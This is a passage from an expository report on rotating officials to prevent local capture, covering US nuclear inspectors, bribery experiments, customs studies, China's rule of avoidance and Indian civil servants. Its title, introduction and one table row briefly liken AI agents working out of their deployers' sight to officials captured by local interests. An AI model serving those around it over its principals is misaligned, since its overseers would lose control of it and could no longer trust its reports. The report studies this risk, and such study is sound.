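# Rotating officials to prevent local capture, from China's rule of avoidance to bank leave rules and AI agents

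## What local capture is and what moving officials is meant to do

Rotation is the planned movement of people between posts, regardless of their performance. States, banks, firms and foreign services use it partly to train their staff and partly out of distrust. An official sent to a distant post may come to serve the people around him instead of those who appointed him, a problem known as local capture. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021), in *Organization of the State*, list some early precautions: Roman rulers often set an outside governor over local councils to oversee tax collection, the French crown barred its officers from holding office where they were born, and imperial China kept district magistrates out of their home districts. People have recently begun to raise the same concern about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser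 or e-mail, often out of sight of whoever deployed them.

In this report, the principal is the ruler, ministry, firm or user on whose behalf someone, the post-holder, holds a post. Tenure is the time one person spends in one post. The permanent staff are the people, such as clerks, deputies and interpreters, who stay in an office when its head moves on.

### An inspector among the inspected

Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants are a good first case because their employer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has argued about the problem in public for more than forty years. The NRC, the federal agency that regulates the plants, posts at least two inspectors to each one. According to its December 2022 fact sheet, *Resident Inspector Program*, they review the operators' logbook in the control room, watch staff test and repair equipment, check that the plant has fixed the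 faults it recorded, and ask employees about safety concerns. They typically live near the plant. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, called them the agency's "eyes and ears" and treated living nearby as a necessary part of the job.

The inspectors depend every day on the people they are there to check. Plant employees write the logbook, run the tests and decide what to tell inspectors informally. To keep some distance between the two sides, the NRC discourages inspectors from joining social activities that include plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors. It also limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, and that limit has changed several times.

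### Where capture comes from

*Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines regulatory capture as regulators acting in the interest of the industry they regulate rather than for the public good. Local capture can also affect people in other posts, such as magistrates and branch managers, and the captors are the people around one post rather than a whole industry. Either kind can happen without a bribe or a dishonest official.

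Officials already have some of the ties that produce local capture when they take a post, such as kin, birthplace, a shared language or an old employer. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess studied this in the Indian Administrative Service, an elite civil service where some recruits serve in their home state and others elsewhere. People who dealt with the officers rated those serving at home as less effective, more corrupt and less able to withstand illegitimate political pressure. The gap came from the more corrupt states. In states with little corruption, home officers did better than outsiders, which suggests that a local tie does harm mainly where somebody nearby wants to exploit it.

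Other ties form while an official is in the post. The obvious ones are friendship and favours. The NRC once suspended an inspector for 30 days without pay because he had taken free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. Shared secrets are probably worse. An official who overlooked a fault last year has a reason to overlook evidence of it this year, because exposing the fault would also expose him.

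The remaining source of capture is reliance on local people for information, which can develop without affection or money. GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* reprinted the manual chapter that NRC supervisors used to judge whether an inspector was losing objectivity. The warning signs included habitually accepting what the plant reported without independent follow-up and reacting to NRC policy in a way that protected the plant. The manual also counted antagonism towards a plant as a loss of objectivity, so the agency did not simply want harsher inspectors.

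Much of the difficulty with rotation arises because these sources of capture change differently over time. Family ties are at full strength when an official arrives, while friendship and complicity take time to grow. Dependence on local informants is greatest at the start and falls as the official learns the place. Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to become thoroughly familiar with a plant. Some added that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, which led them to deeper problems. Quick rotation therefore cuts friendships short but keeps officials dependent on local informants.

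Not every kind of capture is tied to a place. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (2008) distinguishes three forms in data on Australian nursing home inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathising with a home's particular problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had held senior management jobs in the industry tended to be less tough. The other two forms were associated with hoping for a future job in the industry. Moving an inspector with that hope to another nursing home would not remove it.

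"Capture" describes an official's conduct from the principal's point of view. Local people may see the same conduct as good service, and sometimes they are right. Xu, Deserranno and colleagues (2023), in *Bureaucracy*, a survey of research on public officials, cite a finding that during the 1918 pandemic in colonial India, local administrators responded better with disaster relief and fewer people died.

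### What the principal cannot see

The principal is far away and sees little, and most of what he learns comes from the official in the post. Before 1978, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspected nuclear plants from regional offices. GAO found that its inspectors spent only about 25% of their time at plant sites, and much of that time reading records instead of watching work. In June 1977 the commissioners decided to station inspectors at the plants full-time. This gave the agency far better information, but it also meant that some of its employees spent their working lives among the people they inspected.

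Economists call this a tension between delegation and control. An official who knows a place well can adapt to it, but can also use that knowledge for private gain. Rulers of large states had too much territory to supervise their officials closely. The Qing dynasty (1644–1911), China's last, could not govern every locality the same way, and according to *Political Geography of Empire* the Yongzheng emperor (1722–35) built a formal system for ranking local posts.

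If an inspector sends in clean reports on a plant for three years, the plant may be well run or the inspector may have stopped looking. The reports will read much the same either way, so the supervisor cannot easily tell loyalty from good reporting. The NRC's manual shows how hard it is to build a test. It listed two signs in an inspector's favour that involved agreeing with superiors: judging the significance of events in general agreement with regional management, and supporting management's final decisions. On those two items, an inspector who told his superiors what they wanted to hear would have scored better than one who disagreed because he knew the plant better. The manual also told supervisors to look for patterns over single events and to allow for experience, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

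This is also why a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. GAO reported in 1983 that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem. It also reported that Canada's regulator, which had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years and never required them to move, had not identified any potential cases of lost objectivity. But the same report acknowledged that the NRC's measures for testing objectivity were limited. If the tests are weak, they would find few cases whether or not capture is common.

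Rotation appeals to principals because they do not have to prove that a particular official has begun to favor local interests. Everyone moves, so moving an official implies no accusation.

### The tools

A bar by origin, known in China as the "rule of avoidance", forbids people to serve in their home region or alongside close kin. It guards against ties they had before taking a post, but not ties they form afterward.

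Fixed tenure is meant to limit the ties officials form while in a post. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised its limit for resident inspectors from three years to five in 1981, to seven in 1997 and to ten in September 2025. Ferrali and Kim note in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that Brazil sends auditors to a municipality for two weeks, partly to reduce the chance of capture. A limit needs supporting rules to be binding. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) has governed resident inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities since June 2026. Under it, a promotion at the same site does not restart the ten-year clock, and an inspector should not normally return to a facility even after a posting elsewhere.

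Unpredictable postings, including postings by lottery, stop local people from choosing their official or cultivating him in advance. Italian mayors used to nominate their municipalities' auditors, but the state then introduced random assignment in stages. According to a study that Xu, Deserranno and colleagues cite, municipalities with a randomly assigned auditor then performed better on revenue. Unpredictability can also help within a posting. The NRC, for example, tells its fuel-facility inspectors to avoid any pattern in their night and weekend visits.

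Mandatory absence is a required period away from duties during which someone else does the work. It is meant to expose secrets, especially those the post-holder must work daily to keep hidden. The NRC has a similar-looking rule, but its purpose is to preserve inspectors' sense of proportion. Fuel-facility inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting at another site. Decades earlier, a resident inspector had made the case for such visits to GAO, saying in effect that inspectors must judge whether a plant is clean, and that it is hard to know how clean is clean enough after seeing only one.

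The same argument supports moving officials through many posts. Someone who has worked in a dozen places has standards of comparison that don't all come from one set of locals. Circulation is therefore the only tool here that reduces reliance on local information, though it does so slowly. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess found that the median officer in the Indian Administrative Service passed through 13 departments, with a median posting of 14 months. But these officers belong to one state's service for life, so their moves break ties to an office or a district far more than ties to the state's politicians.

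A principal can also leave the official in place and move somebody else, such as the official's supervisor. Some NRC regions gave each resident inspector a new supervisor every three years, for a fresh look at the inspector's work, and sent supervisors to the plants monthly instead of quarterly. GAO preferred measures like these, and recommended that the NRC encourage relocation without requiring it.

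### Four claimed effects and four costs

Defenders of rotation claim it has four effects. It weakens corrupt bargains, because a bribe buys less when the official will soon be gone. It exposes wrongdoing, because a successor opens the files and has no reason to protect their predecessor. It shifts loyalty to the centre. The French royal officers, for example, had no local network and owed their income and standing to the government that sent them. Finally, it gives people broader training. GAO had doubts about making rotation compulsory, but expected that moves between plants would make better inspectors in the long run.

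There is less evidence that rotation has these effects than its popularity suggests. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (2023), a research briefing on customs services, where the practice is widespread, concludes that rotation could reduce corruption but can also significantly disrupt operations and may be ineffective or counterproductive. In NRC (1997), the agency's staff wrote only that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity.

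Moving officials also has drawbacks. Each newcomer relies on the permanent staff, so power can pass to them and local interests can capture them instead. Officials with short postings may rush to extract what they can. Whoever controls the transfers can use them as punishment, and an honest official may be moved for offending someone powerful.

Rotation also loses knowledge, above all the judgement and local familiarity that are hard to write down. If an NRC resident inspector needs one to two years to learn a plant, learning takes up roughly 20 to 40% of a five-year tour and 10 to 20% of a ten-year tour. Handover, the transfer of duties and records from one post-holder to the next, can shorten this period. In its fuel-facility rule, the NRC aims for about three months of overlap but concedes that a long overlap is often unrealistic. Some people also leave the organisation rather than move.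 When the agency began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, its yearly loss of reactor operations inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%, and most of those who left had received notice of such a move or expected one.

The latest change had more to do with staffing than with any new finding about capture. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the Commission's decision to raise the tour limit from seven years to ten because of "continued difficulty" in filling the posts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that NRC staff thought existing safeguards were sufficient to detect any loss of objectivity on longer tours. If they are wrong, the agency has weakened the one precaution that did not depend on detection.

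GAO has argued against compulsory moves for nuclear inspectors but for them at a bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 2020 it listed the rotation of examiners-in-charge, who lead bank examinations, among 11 measures that the FDIC had identified against capture. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO has since urged the FDIC to go further with rotation requirements. Cost may explain the difference, since an examiner can often change banks without moving house, whereas the NRC estimated in 1983 that a resident inspector would lose about $7,700 on each relocation.

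### Cases by date

| Period | Where | Case |
|---|---|---|
| From the third century BCE | Rome | Short terms for provincial governors |
| From the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE) to today | China | The rule of avoidance |
| c. 1300–1922 | Ottoman Empire | Short terms for governors |
| 1644–1911 | Qing China | Clerks, runners and private secretaries who outlasted magistrates |
| Twentieth century to today | Banks | Mandatory absence |
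| Twentieth century to today | Firms and foreign services | Transfers that build loyalty to the organisation |
| Since 1947 | India | Control over civil servants' transfers |
| 2020s | AI agents | Resets of context, memory and access rights |

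## Why short relationships make bribery harder to sustain

Defenders of rotation argue that a bribe buys less from an official who will soon be gone. Neither side can enforce a bribe in court. If a firm pays a customs officer to ignore an undervalued shipment, she can keep the money and charge the full duty anyway, and if she does the favour first, the firm can refuse to pay. Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) point out in *An Experimental Bribery Game* that the exchange therefore has to rely on trust and reciprocity. The hope of more business gives both sides a selfish reason to behave as agreed, and rotation removes that hope.

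### When an official keeps a corrupt promise

Suppose the firm pays first and the official then decides whether to deliver the favor. She gains *b* from the bribe and loses *c* if she delivers, through the effort of justifying an odd decision and any risk that goes with it. If she keeps the money without delivering, the firm never pays her again. If she delivers, they deal again on the same terms with probability *r*, adjusted down a little because she values later money less than money now.

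Once she has the bribe, cheating costs her nothing and brings her nothing more. Delivering costs *c* today. It then brings a profit of *b* − *c* from the next deal, weighted by *r*, the same profit from the deal after that, weighted by *r*², and so on. Those later profits add up to *r*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *r*), so she delivers if

*r*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *r*) ≥ *c*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *r* gives *rb* − *rc* ≥ *c* − *rc*. The *rc* terms cancel, which leaves *rb* ≥ *c*, or

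*r* ≥ *c*/*b*

The official accepts a cost of *c* today for a chance *r* of receiving the bribe *b* again. The cost of the next favour doesn't affect this choice because she can always keep the next bribe and do nothing for it. The firm can stop paying as soon as she cheats, so it will keep paying as long as it expects her to deliver and values the favour more than the bribe.

Even a short relationship can meet this condition. If the bribe is worth three times what the favour costs, *r* need only be one third, which corresponds to a relationship that lasts one and a half deals on average. An official who sees the same importer every month, and who may be moved at any time but stays three years on average, has an *r* of about 0.97. By this reasoning, rotation would stop her from honouring a bribe only if it were worth less than about 3% more than the favour costs her. Rotation would be much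 more effective against bribes from a builder who needs a permit once every few years.

If everybody knows when an official will leave, she has no selfish reason to deliver her last favour, so the firm will not pay for it. Without that future payment, she has no selfish reason to deliver the favour before it, and the same logic applies to every earlier one. In strict theory, a published end date therefore prevents bribery from the start, but people do not seem to reason that far back.

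### Abbink's experiment

In June 1998 the German government issued a directive that required regular staff rotation in posts exposed to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink doubted that anyone could measure the effect in the field, because bribes are secret and governments usually adopt such measures after a scandal, when everyone is more careful anyway. He tested rotation in a laboratory and published the results as a working paper, Abbink (1999), *Staff Rotation*, and then as a journal article, Abbink (2004), *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

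Students in Bonn played a game with real money, half as firms and half as officials. The instructions did not mention bribery. In each round, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer its official between 1 and 9 talers. If the official accepted, the firm paid the offer and the official received three times as much, on the assumption that a given sum means more to an official than to a firm. The official then chose between an honest decision and a manipulated one. The honest decision gave each of them 36 talers. The manipulated one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The table gives the payoffs with no bribe and with a bribe of 6.

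| | Firm | Official | Each of 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, manipulated decision | 48 | 48 | −3 |

Delivering costs the official 6 talers, the difference between 54 and 48. A bribe of *t* talers is worth 3*t* to her, so the condition becomes *r* ≥ 6/(3*t*), or 2/*t*. For a bribe of 6, *r* must be at least one third, and for the maximum bribe of 9, at least two ninths. A bribe of 2 is enough only if another deal is certain, and a bribe of 1 is never enough.

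This is an approximation, because the game had 30 rounds and the players knew it. Abbink and colleagues proved that if everyone cared only about their own earnings, no firm would ever pay a bribe. But when they ran simpler versions of the game with fixed pairs, bribery rose for about ten rounds, held steady and fell only in the last few. So for most of the session, the players behaved as if the relationship had no end date.

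Abbink's version also carried a risk of discovery. Each time an official accepted a bribe, the computer expelled both players with a probability of 0.3% and wiped out everything they had earned. Over 30 accepted bribes, the risk of expulsion was 8.6%. The students tended to underestimate such cumulative risks, but in fixed pairs the threat still cut the average offer by roughly 35%. Harm to the other players had almost no effect on how often officials manipulated decisions.

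Abbink compared the 18 fixed pairs who had already played the version with expulsion with three new sessions in which the computer drew new pairs every round. Players could not recognise their partners, so a firm could not refuse to pay an official who had cheated it earlier, and *r* was effectively zero for any one official.

The average offer fell from 2.93 talers in fixed pairs to 1.65 in changing pairs, and the share of rounds with a manipulated decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Even after receiving an offer, officials in changing pairs manipulated the decision less often than those in fixed pairs. They did not reject offers any more often, so many of them evidently took the money and then made the honest decision, as the condition predicts.

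The samples were small. The fixed pairs gave 18 independent observations, one per pair. In the new sessions, players affected one another as they changed partners, so Abbink had only nine independent observations, one for each group of three firms and three officials. The fall in manipulated decisions passed a stricter statistical test than the fall in offers. The two sets of sessions also took place four months apart, with different students, so something other than the matching could have contributed a little.

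### Why some bribery survived

Officials manipulated one decision in seven. If *r* was effectively zero, self-interested officials should never have delivered and firms should have stopped paying. Some officials probably delivered regardless of *r* because they return favours even to strangers they will not meet again, a behaviour Abbink notes from earlier experiments on trust.

Firms also learned about officials in general. Of the 18 firms that had experienced both kinds of decision, 16 offered more after a manipulated decision than after an honest one, although they were probably about to face a different official. The average difference was 1.20 talers, compared with 3.43 in fixed pairs, where the firm could reward the same official. A firm that has found one customs officer willing to take a bribe may reasonably try the next one. Where corruption is common, the reputation of the whole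 office can partly replace a personal relationship, and moving individuals does not change that reputation.

The design may have had another flaw, because the groups were so small that the computer paired a firm with the same official again one time in three. Abbink did not tell the players this, but an official who disappointed a firm could still face that firm, now more cautious, in the next round.

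Real rotation is much slower than in Abbink's experiment, where partners changed every round. According to U4, the German directive moves federal employees in vulnerable areas every five years. Abbink's result is therefore closer to the most that rotation could achieve than to what a ministry should expect. The game also left out training and lost familiarity with the work, which Abbink said had to be weighed against the gain.

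### Strangers in China and Germany

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery experiments with fixed and changing partners in both countries. Officials in both were less likely to reciprocate a bribe when partners changed. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The effect was not statistically significant among Chinese firms.

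According to U4's summary, Bühren attributes the gap to *guanxi*, the Chinese term for strong social ties of trust and reciprocity. A firm used to such ties may expect a stranger to return a favour too. This is plausible, but the experiment compared two groups of players and did not vary the social norm itself, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. The Chinese firms' confidence was also partly misplaced, since Chinese officials did cheat strangers more often. It is unclear whether the firms would have noticed this with more experience, which matters because real rotation gives bribers years to adjust.

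Rotation might also work when officials are not tempted to cheat the briber. In *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating any bribe they took. The condition *r* ≥ *c*/*b* does not apply to them, because accepting the money already means delivering the favor. The danger for the firm is then that the official reports the bribe, as the title of the journal version, *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (2020), suggests.

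Changing partners did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted, and with it the number of inefficient decisions. Firms kept making offers that officials rarely accepted. This pattern was consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose what pays them best but sometimes make mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them little.

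Rotation reduced corrupt decisions in all three experiments, but its effect on firms' offers was much less consistent. An agency that judged its rotation policy by counting attempted bribes could conclude that the policy had failed even if officials were turning down more bribes.

### Evidence from customs

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. U4 cites a 2017 review that found no field studies of staff rotation, either qualitative or statistical. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. Moldova's customs administration moved 168 people in the second half of 2002 and reported that its office in the city of Cahul, after 80% of the staff had changed, collected more in one week than in the whole previous month. That claim comes from the agency that ran the policy, and a few large shipments could explain a single week's increase. In Kenya, 70% of 107 people working in customs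 roles agreed that rotation had raised revenue, but this was a survey of opinion. Bank loans are easier to study, because a bad loan eventually shows up in the accounts.

The best evidence on the mechanism comes from Tunisia, where a computer assigns customs officers to shipments at random. Leone, Grubman and Mbarek (2022), in *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade*, paid 18 traders, the middlemen who clear goods for importers, to report on their shipments, including any bribes. The traders paid bribes in 57% of dealings. Each earlier meeting between a trader and the officer who first handled the shipment lowered the tax paid by almost 1%. The median pair had met 13 times, which on that estimate would mean about a tenth less tax than at a first meeting.

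Bribes also became smaller as the relationship lengthened, by roughly 0.8% per meeting. Leone and colleagues explain this by trust. As the two sides come to know each other, the deal becomes less risky, so they evade more tax, and an officer who feels safer may accept a smaller bribe. In terms of the condition, familiarity lowers *c* as well as raising *r*. Rotation therefore hinders bribery more than the arithmetic about monthly meetings suggested, because each new officer has to build that trust again.

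These findings rest on what traders reported, and ten of the 18 traders supplied most of the data. The findings do not hold up when the researchers control for the logarithm of the tax owed, though the researchers consider this harmless. The study also measured how long relationships lasted and did not test a rotation policy, although Tunisia does move its inspectors between ports every two or three years.

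Bribers may respond to random assignment by getting around it, as appears to have happened at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. The rules there required a computer to assign inspectors at random, which in principle broke up relationships almost as thoroughly as Abbink's software did. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that certain inspectors handled certain brokers' declarations far more often than chance allowed. The inspectors cleared these declarations, about 10% of the total, faster and found fraud in them less often. The researchers did not observe any bribes, but the pattern fitted a scheme in which brokers paid computer staff or the port manager for the inspector they wanted. Inspectors who had served longer at the port were more likely to take part.

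When customs had an outside organisation assign declarations, the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Within a few months, computer staff had found a way to withhold declarations covering 7.2% of all imports from the organisation, and the old pairings resumed.

The condition assumes that the firm's partner is one official. If she belongs to a network whose members honour each other's bargains, the firm need not meet her again, and *r* stays high however often she moves. U4 reports that corrupt networks in Serbian customs in the 1990s quickly adapted to new border crossings. A broker who deals with every new arrival can have a similar effect. In a theoretical model by Bayar that U4 describes, rotation can even increase corruption, because a broker spreads the cost of winning over each newcomer across many clients. Faster rotation can discourage the broker too, but more experience is lost.

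Rotation also gives officials postings and schedules to sell. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes for lucrative postings and then took more from traders to recover the money, as people who buy offices have long done. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminal groups, who then knew which officers would be working where.

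## China's rule of avoidance and modern tests of it

The bribery experiments paired strangers, so they could not test a ban on officials serving in their home areas. Chinese rulers have kept some version of this ban, the rule of avoidance, for most of the past two thousand years, and the Chinese record shows how a state can combine it with lotteries and short postings. The rule left few local officials to compare with outsiders, so the record is weak evidence of what the ban achieved by itself. Two studies of Indian civil servants come closer to isolating the effect of such a ban.

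### From the Han to the Qing

The rule of avoidance began under the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE), which barred officials from governing the places they came from. Later Han rules also barred members of families linked by marriage from holding office over one another. Under the Sui (581–618), local officials served for three or four years and could not bring their parents or any son over fifteen with them, presumably because a grown son could do business in his father's name.

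Tang emperors (618–907) barred men from holding office in their home prefectures and counties. The first Ming emperor, who took power in 1368, sent northerners to govern the south and southerners to govern the north. His successors replaced this with a ban on serving in one's home province, which exempted school officials. The Qing (1644–1911) kept the provincial ban and added a minimum distance, so that a man from a border county could not take a post just across the provincial line. Close relatives could not serve in the same chain of command, and the junior one normally had to move.

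Most of these extensions closed a loophole in an earlier version. They also sent officials farther from anywhere they knew, and a southerner in a northern county might not understand the people who came to his court. The Qing did allow for local ties in at least one place, Qufu, the home of Confucius, where the government customarily consulted his descendants before choosing the magistrate, the official who ran the county.

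### How a Qing magistrate got his county

A magistrate collected taxes, judged lawsuits and kept order, so the power to choose him was valuable. By the early eighteenth century the Board of Personnel, the ministry in charge of civil appointments, assigned men to most of these posts by drawing lots. The candidates came from its lists of men who had passed the examinations, men who had bought a qualification for office and officials due for promotion.

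The lottery made it harder for people at court to steer a friend into a rich county, but it took no account of how hard each county was to run. *Political Geography of Empire* describes a draw in 1800 that sent Ma Qipeng, a forty-year-old with no degree and no experience, to Juye, a county on the Grand Canal, which linked northern and southern China. He had bought his office and paid extra to enter the draw sooner. That same year the provincial governor asked for the right to choose Juye's magistrates himself. Ma's later promotions suggest that he did the job well enough, though nobody could have known he would when he drew the lot.

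The Yongzheng emperor had tried to reduce such mismatches much earlier. In 1723 he exempted some counties along the main waterways from the lottery, and later others along the coast. In 1728 Jin Hong, an official in the southern province of Guangxi, proposed a more systematic scheme with four labels.

| Label | What it marked |
|---|---|
| *Chong* | A place on a busy highway |
| *Fan* | A large amount of complicated official business |
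| *Pi* | A tendency to fall behind with taxes |
| *Nan* | Violent customs, frequent theft and a "wicked" population |

The Board introduced the labels in 1732. For a county with three or four labels, the governor proposed a magistrate, who normally had to have held office before, and Beijing approved or refused the choice. By 1800 governors could propose magistrates for roughly a third of the counties in Shandong, a province in the north-east. Novices ran 20% of the Shandong counties with four labels, 32% of those with three, and well over 60% of the routine ones.

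The scheme also let governors sell appointments, which they could not do when posts were assigned by lot, though lots ignored a candidate's ability. Chen Juecheng, an official who wanted to run Pu County in Shandong, provided 1,000 taels of silver for a jade plaque for the governor, Guo Tai, and paid another 1,000 in cash after Guo Tai recommended him. Pu had gone from no labels to three in the 1770s, while Guo Tai was rising through the provincial administration, and he seems to have had counties relabelled so that he could sell the posts. The court sentenced Guo Tai to death in 1782, but many of his labels stayed in force until the dynasty fell.

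The lottery also covered far fewer posts than the rules suggest. Under the regulations, the Board drew lots for 23 men a month, but its records show about ten a month in 1750, at most 33% of all magistrate appointments. That share fell to 22% by 1800 and 18% by 1850. Many other candidates drew a lot for a province rather than a county, and worked in the provincial capital until the governor found them a post.

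Governors could therefore keep men they trusted. By 1800, Wang Daoheng was seventy and had served in about a dozen Shandong counties over 43 years. The rule of avoidance kept him out of his native province but did not stop him from becoming well established in another.

### How long officials stayed

Magistrates generally had to complete three years of service before a governor could transfer them to a priority county. The Board's official procedure implied postings of about the same length. If it filled 944 counties by appointing 23 men a month, or 276 a year, each man would have stayed for about 3.4 years. Real postings were shorter because men fell ill, went home to mourn a parent or lost the post as a punishment. Chu and Saywell (1984), in *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty*, give these figures:

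| Post | Period | Under one year | Under three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| District magistrate | 1644–1911 | 49.0% | 78.8% |
| Prefect, who oversaw several counties | 1644–1911 | 46.7% | 76.1% |
| Provincial judge | 1796–1908 | 40.1% | 89.6% |
| Financial commissioner of a province | 1796–1908 | 45.9% | 81.6% |

More than a third of the magistrates who left within a year were promoted, so a quick move was often a good sign for the official. Governors-general, the most senior officials outside the capital, usually ran two provinces each. They stayed about 2.9 years in a posting and averaged five years and two months across all their postings at that rank.

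Although postings were short, the officials in charge at any given moment were relatively experienced. *Organizational Demography of the Qing Civil Service, 1830–1911* (Campbell and Gao 2023) traced the careers of nearly all civil officials with formal appointments, about 13,000 at any one time. Many left the service in their first year, and most served only a short time. But those who stayed could hold one post after another for decades, so they made up a larger share of the officials in post at any moment than of everyone who entered the service.

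But experience in government is different from knowledge of a place. If a county took as long to learn as an American nuclear plant, about half of Qing magistrates left while they were still learning and relying on the clerks and runners who stayed. Magistrates in Joseon Korea (1392–1910) seem to have had little more time, with average tenures of one to two years in a county.

### Did the rule prevent regional power?

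Historians commonly say the rule helped stop civil officials from building regional power bases. A governor-general had military, judicial and financial powers over a territory as large as many kingdoms, yet civil governors hardly ever used such powers against the throne. The great provincial revolt of the early Qing, in 1673, came from generals whom the dynasty had left in control of southern provinces for years. Career data also fit this view, since about three quarters of governors-general had never been governor of any of the provinces they later ran.

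The Qing court used several other controls alongside the rule of avoidance, so it is hard to give the rule sole credit. The court moved governors-general often and punished them freely. About a quarter of their tenures ended in demotion or dismissal, and in Chihli, the province around Beijing, 53.5% did. An outsider who expected to leave within three years and feared dismissal had several reasons not to build a local following.

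Historians disagree most about the later nineteenth century. During the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), a civil war that the regular armies could not win, the court let Zeng Guofan raise an army in his home province, Hunan. Li Hongzhang then raised another in his home province, Anhui. Both recruited through the family, school and village ties that the rule of avoidance was meant to keep out of government, and those ties helped make the armies effective. Some historians trace the warlords who divided China after 1911 back to these armies. Others reply that the court could still move and dismiss its governors.

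The figures that Chu and Saywell collected support parts of both views. The court appointed more men with military backgrounds as governors-general late in the dynasty. Ten of the 23 governors-general from Hunan held neither of the two highest examination degrees, probably in part because war had given them another way to win promotion. But dismissals reached their final peak in the 1880s, two decades after the rebellion, so the court had not lost control of its most senior provincial officials.

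Beijing's control over magistrates may have weakened sooner. Qing regulations treated a plague of locusts as evidence of a magistrate's negligence and called for his removal. Campbell and Gao (2026), in *The Impact of Crises on the Careers of County Magistrates*, found that infestations made officials more likely to leave the service, and concluded that the state enforced the rules before 1880 but not afterwards. They also found no systematic trend in the effect over time, so 1880 is best treated as an approximate date. If it is roughly right, magistrates in the dynasty's last decades were still outsiders but had less reason to fear Beijing.

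China's rulers still prefer outsiders for provincial posts. Only 18% of provincial leaders serve in their home province, according to a figure cited in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (Bhavnani and Lee, 2017).

### A test with Indian civil servants

The Indian Administrative Service allows a better test because it reserves about a third of the places in each state for recruits from that state. Recruits who did better in the entrance exam have priority for a posting at home, so home officers may be stronger candidates to begin with, and a simple comparison with outsiders could hide a harmful effect of serving at home. When Xu and colleagues made that comparison, home officers looked as effective as outsiders.

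The assignment rule offered a way around this. Each year the service groups recruits by home state and caste category and ranks them within each group. A recruit who is alone in her group is almost certain to get her home state if it has a vacancy, but if she has rivals, one of them may take the place. Whether she has rivals depends mostly on who else from her state and caste category passed the exam that year, which is largely a matter of luck.

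Being alone in a group raised the chance of a home posting by about 23 percentage points. Xu and colleagues compared the later ratings of officers with and without rivals in their group, allowing for differences between groups and years of entry. In essence, they divided the gap in ratings by the gap in home postings to estimate the effect of serving at home. This works only if being alone in a group affects later performance just through the chance of a home posting. The researchers found that the two sets of officers had similar backgrounds, apart from the share of women, and that the results also held when they looked only at men.

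The ratings came from interviews in 2012 and 2013 with 831 senior civil servants, politicians, editors, business leaders and heads of voluntary organisations, who scored 1,472 officers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as effectiveness and honesty. A home posting lowered an officer's effectiveness score by 0.28 points, about half the gap in scores between officers who had been suspended and those who had not.

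These scores are opinions, and people who expect home officers to be corrupt might rate them lower for that reason. The result held when Xu and colleagues compared only scores given by the same person, which removes differences between harsh and lenient raters. They also found no sign that raters judged home officers more severely for a suspension or gave them less credit for a good exam result. This makes simple prejudice a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out a shared belief that home officers do favours for their friends.

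Suspensions are a less subjective measure, but a weaker one. Home officers were more likely to be under suspension at the time of the survey, although from 1980 to 2019 they were no more likely on average to be suspended. A difference appeared only as a state's corruption score rose. Suspension may also be political, since officers with local allies also have local enemies, who may have them suspended regardless of their conduct.

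A home posting lowered officers' ratings most in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, and had no effect or a positive one in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala. The harm was still concentrated in more corrupt states after adjusting for differences in development, so the link with corruption does not simply reflect poverty. In the less corrupt states, home officers scored slightly better than others, which is good evidence that local ties did little harm there but much weaker evidence that they helped. The survey covered only 14 states, so some other difference between them could also explain part of the pattern.

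The gap between home officers and outsiders did not close as officers grew more senior, even though outsiders also make friends and learn who matters in a state over a career. In the more corrupt states, the gap was widest in the highest pay grade. The ties officers brought with them seem to have mattered more than those they formed later, though senior posts may simply have given home officers more to trade.

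In the more corrupt states, home officers also did worse when more of their year's intake came from the same state. Officials who share a background may more easily form corrupt networks that survive rotation.

Politicians were probably part of these networks. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess found in an earlier version of the study, *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (2018), that home officers were more likely to win promotion late in their careers, despite their poorer reputation. Newly elected chief ministers, who head the state governments, favoured home officers from their own home district. Politicians could also reward such officers through their control over transfers.

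### Where local officers built more schools

Bhavnani and Lee judged local officers in the same service more favourably. Some people they interviewed in Bihar thought that outsiders were the corrupt ones, and one complained that officers from the south "steal everything and take it back to Chennai". Others in India thought that local officers were the corrupt ones. Local business families like to marry their daughters to civil servants, who then end up doing favours for their in-laws.

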